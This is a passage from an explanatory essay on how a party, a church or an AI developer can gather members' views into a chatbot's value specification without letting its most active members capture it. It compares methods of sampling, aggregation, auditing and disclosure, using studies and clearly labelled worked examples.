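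The party could run the same calculation with attendance at meetings in place of politics. Suppose members at position 7 choose an answer that supports the policy unconditionally 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 45% of the time. If these enthusiasts supply 37.5% of the ratings, as they did of the comments, the unconditional answer wins 58% of comparisons, and "prefer unconditional support" appears on the recovered list. Reweighting the enthusiasts to their true 10% of the membership lowers the figure to 48.5%, and the principle drops off the list.

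### Do members accept the text?

Written principles are easier to inspect than reward models, but a well-made text can still be unrepresentative. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) judges AI constitutions by qualities such as coherence, feasibility and generality, and one faction's manifesto could do well on all of these.

The simplest check is to ask members whether they accept each principle and to report the answers of active members separately from those of other members. Parts of this have been done. The survey behind the Swiss AI Charter asked residents about each article, but not about how committed they were. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites a public vote on statements for an AI constitution, with results shown separately for two opinion groups. The groups disagreed substantially on a number of statements, and the larger one won. These results identify a losing minority but don't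 show whether its members are more or less committed than the rest. Reporting approval by level of commitment is only a proposal so far, but it would need just a few extra questions.

High approval may not mean much if the principles are vague. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their doubts about ratings to approval of abstract principles, which can also depend on wording. They suggest asking people about equivalent versions of a principle, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", to see whether they accept both. They also suggest having people choose between principles in a concrete case, to see whether their approval predicts their choice. They do not report having run either test.

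### Do members accept the answers?

Approving a text doesn't determine how a model will apply it. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using lists of principles recovered from ratings. When a language model read the whole list and chose the better answer, it agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time. Rewriting the vaguer principles raised this to 78%.

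Different models also disagreed about which of two answers a single principle favoured in about 27% of cases. Much of this disagreement is inconsistency rather than a difference in interpretation, since one model asked twice disagreed with itself in about 20% of cases. Either way, members who approve a principle don't know which answers they will get. The researchers suggest swapping the model that applies the principles and having people review the cases where the verdict changes.

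A more direct check is to show members the chatbot's finished answers. Suppose the party writes that it "supports the policy where this is fair and affordable", and 95% of both active and other members approve this wording. The chatbot could interpret it as position 5, 6 or 7. In the table, members are assumed to accept any answer within one point of their own position, and the active members are the 160 who sent comments.

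| What members are asked to accept | Active members | Other members | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| An answer at position 5 | 59% | 84% | 80% |
| An answer at position 6 | 88% | 55% | 60% |
| An answer at position 7 | 69% | 23% | 30% |

Members disagree about the answers in a way that the text doesn't show. Active members prefer an answer at 6, and the others prefer one at 5. This two-part check, in which the same people judge the principle and then its results, is also a proposal. The party should repeat the check whenever it changes the model that interprets the text, as the Apertus team did in 2026.

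### What changes without one subgroup?

The remaining check is to remove or reweight one subgroup's contribution and build the specification again. For a text based on a vote, this means recounting without the active members' votes to see which principles still pass. For a reward model trained on ratings, it means training another model.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers, mostly on subjects related to gender. They trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives, women and men, and White and Black participants, and repeated this with seven language models.

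The models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its judgments agreed with human experts' 85% of the time. Conservatives had given the same answers higher marks for emotional awareness than liberals had, so the models trained on their ratings may have learned a more lenient standard rather than a preference for less emotional awareness.

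How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than who the raters were. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority verdicts and 0.039 for using only unanimous ratings. An auditor who changes the raters should therefore keep the rest of the training the same.

Ali and colleagues replaced one group entirely with another, whereas a party would usually remove a small part of a mixed group. If the effect is proportional to the share of ratings, removing a subgroup that supplied a tenth of them would shrink a 5-point difference to half a point, which is easy to miss. The party should also remove random sets of ratings of the same size several times, to see how much the result varies by chance.

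Even a clear change doesn't prove capture, because removing members who have only their fair share of influence also changes the result. Removing the 100 members at position 7 lowers the invented party's average from 4.9 to 4.7. Among the 160 members who commented, removing the 60 at position 7 lowers the average from 5.9 to 5.25, nearly three times as much. The sign of capture is this excess over the fall that equal weight would produce.

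## Which designs make a specification harder to capture?

If an audit finds that a party's active members have too much weight, the party can ask different people, combine their answers by a different rule, ask them for something other than ratings, or change how the chatbot presents the result. No single change prevents every way of gaining extra weight, so a party will probably need more than one.

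### Choosing who takes part

A developer can recruit people who resemble the population instead of waiting for volunteers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023 with 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the country by age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it.

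They had first screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. At the time, 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. If generative AI was about equally familiar, the filter excluded roughly two in five adults. Moderators then cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275. Most of the cuts sound harmless, such as duplicates and nonsense, but the moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so.

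The trained model matched the opinions of every American political group less closely than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this was because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give opinions more often. People may want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics, so a party should decide whether to ask members for their positions or for what they want from the chatbot.

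A citizens' assembly involves fewer people but gives them much more time. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of the 177 volunteers at random, giving some kinds of people a higher chance of selection so that the group would resemble the region's population.

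| | Answered the survey (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Places self on the right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The weighted draw partly corrected the shortage of right-wing volunteers, although the 8.1% figure represents three people. It overcorrected the surplus of graduates. It couldn't correct for traits the organisers hadn't included, and the 40 participants were engaged citizens who voted regularly. To avoid a similar bias, a party would have to include attendance at meetings among the traits it balances.

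Nine out of ten letters also went unanswered, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who knew little about AI. This resembles the American filter, except that people excluded themselves. Random invitations don't fix this. If the invented party wrote to 500 randomly chosen members and they responded at the same rates as before, their replies would still average about 5.9 instead of 4.9.

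Four days of discussion also give the organisers influence. A professor at the EPFL AI Center gave the first expert talk, which covered open models and Swiss initiatives. The assembly later recommended lasting funding for AI research, naming EPFL and the Apertus project as examples. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they might have supported Apertus anyway. Even so, a party should let someone other than its head office choose the speakers.

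The assembly produced 20 policy proposals rather than values for an AI. It did ask for AI that respects "Swiss values", such as neutrality, humanitarianism, democracy, peace and diplomacy. The Swiss AI Charter had started from neutrality, consensus and federalism, so the two lists share only neutrality.

### Public input at AI companies since 2023

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who could all read English, ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and an internal review adopted some of these, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. In March 2026, it still listed this kind of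 work among the public feedback methods it was investing in.

Anthropic has since surveyed a broader public, including people who don't use AI. Its Public Record, a weighted survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, measures attitudes but doesn't collect principles for training. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes Anthropic's meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition, but hopes the meetings will inform Claude's constitution. Scholars and clergy are among the most committed members of their traditions, so their views may not be typical.

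One attendee told Scientific American that everybody was interested in listening, but that there was "a question of what do we do with this information". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, makes the stronger objection that Claude's constitution leaves Anthropic to decide these questions, when some of them belong to legislatures and the public. The newer projects involve more people and more countries than the 2023 experiment, but company staff decide what to do with the input, whereas in 2023 the votes largely determined which principles the model learned.

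### Combining views without a single winner

Huang and colleagues used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they had voted. They scored each statement by multiplying its approval rates in the two groups. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 85% approval in both groups would just have missed it.

This rule lets a small group block a principle but not impose one. Suppose the software divided the invented party into 100 enthusiasts and 900 others. A principle approved by every enthusiast and 30% of the others would score only 0.3 and fail. A principle approved by 90% of the others and 20% of the enthusiasts would also fail, with a score of 0.18, even though 83% of the party supported it.

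Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each group influence roughly in proportion to its size instead. They call this population-proportional alignment. A group here is everyone who has the same favourite answer, and the developer doesn't need to know who they are. For each answer, the developer finds its lowest win rate against any rival. If an answer wins only 40% of its comparisons with some rival, at most 40% of raters can have it as their favourite, because those raters would always have chosen it. The chatbot then gives answers at random, with these chances:

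chance of an answer = its lowest win rate / total of all answers' lowest win rates

In the earlier example with three answers, 600 members liked A best and 400 liked B best. The lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for the clumsy answer C, so the chatbot gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Under the Borda count, the 400 could make B win by pretending to prefer C to A. That lie wouldn't help them here, because A's lowest win rate would still be 60%.

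The table applies the method to the invented party's policy, assuming that members prefer the answer closer to their own position and split evenly when two are equally close.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Lowest win rate | 10% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that the chatbot gives this answer | 6.7% | 26.7% | 40% | 20% | 6.7% |

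Every group gets at least two-thirds of its share. The developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone by dividing 1 by the total of the lowest win rates, which is 1.5 here. Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a group can gain by lying. In general, a group that makes up a tenth of raters can't raise its favourite's chance above 55%. This is a weak limit, but it is tighter for an unpopular answer. The enthusiasts at position 7 could get at most 10%, which is their true share.

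The guarantee can be much weaker in other cases. Different populations can produce identical comparisons, so no method that uses only comparisons can always guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of possible answers. With seven possible answers, that limit is about 29% of a group's share.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred ordinary RLHF's recommendations to a random film 78% of the time, but some groups never got their favourite. The proportional method gave every group at least 49% of its share, but people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time. A setting in the method moves it gradually from one result towards the other.

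The results were weaker when Kim and colleagues trained a small language model. On made-up questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group got 9% of its share with their method and none with a standard method. On two more realistic tests, the worst-served group got 14% and 50% with their method, compared with 13% and 38% with the standard one.

The guarantee to each group covers only its favourite answer, but the win rates also reflect people's lower-ranked preferences, so the method can find a compromise. In the earlier case of 1,000 members with different favourites but the same second choice, letting a random member decide never produced that shared second choice. The proportional method would choose it about half the time, because 99.9% of members prefer it to any one member's favourite.

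### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which learns separate reward models for different groups of raters, then trains the AI to raise the least satisfied group's satisfaction. This could suit a family-advice chatbot, where an answer acceptable to most members might leave a few destitute.

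The weakness is that a group's size doesn't matter once the method identifies it as a group. If members of the invented party are less satisfied the further an answer is from their position, the method chooses 5, the midpoint between the lowest and highest positions anyone holds (3 and 7). If ten people at position 1 joined, the answer would drop to 4.

The next table compares this with the proportional method and with the median, which does well against exaggeration on a single scale.

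| Who supplies the ratings | Median | Proportional method, average answer | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 members | 5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Only the 160 who sent comments | 6 | 5.8 | 5 |
| All 1,000 and ten newcomers at position 1 | 5 | 4.9 | 4 |

The proportional method treats whoever supplied the ratings as the population, so it does little about unequal participation. Position 7's share of the answers rises from 6.7% to 25.5% when only the 160 take part. The rule that protects the worst-off group avoids that problem because it ignores group size, but for the same reason a handful of newcomers can change the result. For a party that has promised equal weight, the median or the proportional method with a random sample seems the better choice. The worst-off rule is easier to defend as a limit on what the majority may do to somebody than as a way of finding the party's view.

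### Asking which value is wiser

All these rules take people's preferences as they are. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that this ignores what people learn from experience and from one another. They also object that voting on short statements favors vague ones. The 2023 public constitution, for example, included a principle to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

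The alternative, the moral graph, starts with a question such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Each participant discusses the question with GPT-4, which prompts them to describe what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. Someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" might end up describing how they would help the girl find people with more life experience. GPT-4 then writes up the answer as a "values card".

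Participants then read short stories, also by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another, and say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, then finds the top values. A value ranks higher if the values it was judged wiser than are themselves highly ranked.

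The researchers tried this on three questions with 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and politics. The result had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgments formed only one small loop. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly. Comparison groups that had voted on statements, as in the 2023 experiment, gave lower ratings.

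These figures are encouraging, but a person can feel well represented after a friendly 15-minute interview and still have little effect on the result. The trial also ended once the graph was built, so participants never judged a chatbot trained on it. The method deliberately removes policy positions, which are what a party most needs to state, so two members could agree that informed choice is the wisest value and still disagree about the party's policy.

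### Expert values as remedy or capture

Klingefjord and colleagues want the values of people with relevant experience to rise in the ranking without anyone naming the experts in advance. To test this, they found 60 conversations with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "informed autonomy", appeared in about 13 of them (22%). As the researchers included more participants' judgments, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The result covers only one value on one question, and most of the women with this experience had named a different value.

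Whether this is capture depends on who gives the experts their influence. If ordinary members hear what an experienced member values and sincerely judge it wiser than their own view, they have chosen to defer, and a party that promised them equal weight has kept its promise. That isn't true if the committed members do the judging. Among the 160 people who commented on the invented party's policy, 110 are at positions 6 or 7, enough to win every majority vote. People at those positions would make up about 30% of a random sample of members.

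GPT-4 may also have too much influence. The researchers instructed it to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they accept that a convincing story could sway people. A party could test this by showing half the judges a story in which the same person makes the opposite change. If most people in both halves say that the person became wiser, their judgments depend on the storytelling rather than on the values.

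The trial tested the method only with well-meaning people who started with slogans, not against a group trying to manipulate the result. All three creators of the moral graph co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which warns that political slogans can capture systems whose values are plain text. The paper calls for more structured descriptions of values, including some like the values cards, but calls this approach "still mostly theoretical".

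### One answer or several

A specification can represent more than one position within a group. Kim and colleagues summarise three forms of pluralistic alignment that Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, give different answers as often as people in the population would, or adapt to the views a user asks for.

The first two can be combined in a single reply. When asked about the policy, the invented party's chatbot could say that 60% of members support it, 30% are neutral and 10% are opposed. Enthusiasts then have no single party answer to fight over, and the reply still includes the opponents' view. But the party needs a good survey for every such question, and somebody must decide which positions are too rare or unreasonable to mention. Reporting a range of views also doesn't help when the AI has to act, for example by approving or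 refusing a benefit claim.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows what can be lost when a developer shortens a list of criteria. It includes two versions of the criteria that OpenAI's participants wrote or rated for judging answers. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per question, including conflicting ones, while the core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible ones. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a request to explain the Islamic context and another to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core version omits both but tells the model to mention gender equality.

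Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Both versions predicted the crowd's average ranking of answers about equally well, matching it in 76% and 75% of comparisons. Shortening the list could still have dropped a minority's criteria, because removing them may barely change an average ranking.

The full version has a different weakness. Its scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so each of these was rated only by the person who wrote it. If that person gave it the maximum of 10, it counts as much as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average. Keeping everyone's views therefore doesn't prevent capture if the developer combines them in a way that favours the keenest participants.

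Letting users choose whose views the model gives avoids this contest. A member could ask for the view of the party's moderates or its enthusiasts, and no faction would control the answer. However, somebody still has to write the default, which most people will probably leave unchanged. A model asked to speak for "the moderates" may also fall back on a stereotype of them. And this option does little for a voter who wants to know what the party will do in government.

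### When a group wants one voice

A party could reasonably object that it exists to turn many opinions into one programme. If its chatbot told voters that members were divided, rivals would quote it, and voters would still not know how the party's members of parliament intended to vote. A church has a stronger objection if it believes its doctrine is true whatever its members think, because reporting that 40% of believers disagree might seem to invite a vote on the doctrine.

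Both are good reasons for a chatbot to give the official line, which is one of the standards a group may choose, but they don't justify presenting that line as the members' opinion. Suppose the invented party's congress has adopted position 4. The chatbot can say the party is officially neutral without mentioning that 60% of members support the policy. But if a user asks what members think, it should give the survey result or say it doesn't know.

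### What a publisher should disclose

OpenAI's account of its 2025 study is a good example to follow because it lists the study's weaknesses. OpenAI says that the choice of prompts shaped the feedback, that the English requirement biased the sample, and that the model applying the Model Spec had to interpret vague passages. It also says that it left disagreement among participants, which matters most for detecting capture, to future research.

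The most important thing to disclose is the standard of representation, because capture is judged against it. For the invented party, a full disclosure might read like this (the new figures are made up):

- The chatbot gives equal weight to all 1,000 members. Supporters who haven't joined do not count.
- The party wrote to 400 members chosen at random, and 240 replied after two reminders. Members who attend meetings replied more often, so the party gave their answers less weight.
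- Head office wrote 40 of the 50 questions, and members proposed the other ten.
- The chatbot follows the median answer. On the policy, that is 5. Weighting members by their distance from neutral would make it 6.
- The leadership rejected two of the resulting principles. Both are published with the reasons.
- The disclosure names the model that interprets the principles. In the latest audit, the chatbot's tilt towards active members was 0.1 overall and 0.4 on taxes.

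A church that wants its chatbot to teach official doctrine could publish much less. It would need to name the texts, the body that approved them and the model used to interpret them, and to say that the answers are not based on a survey of believers.
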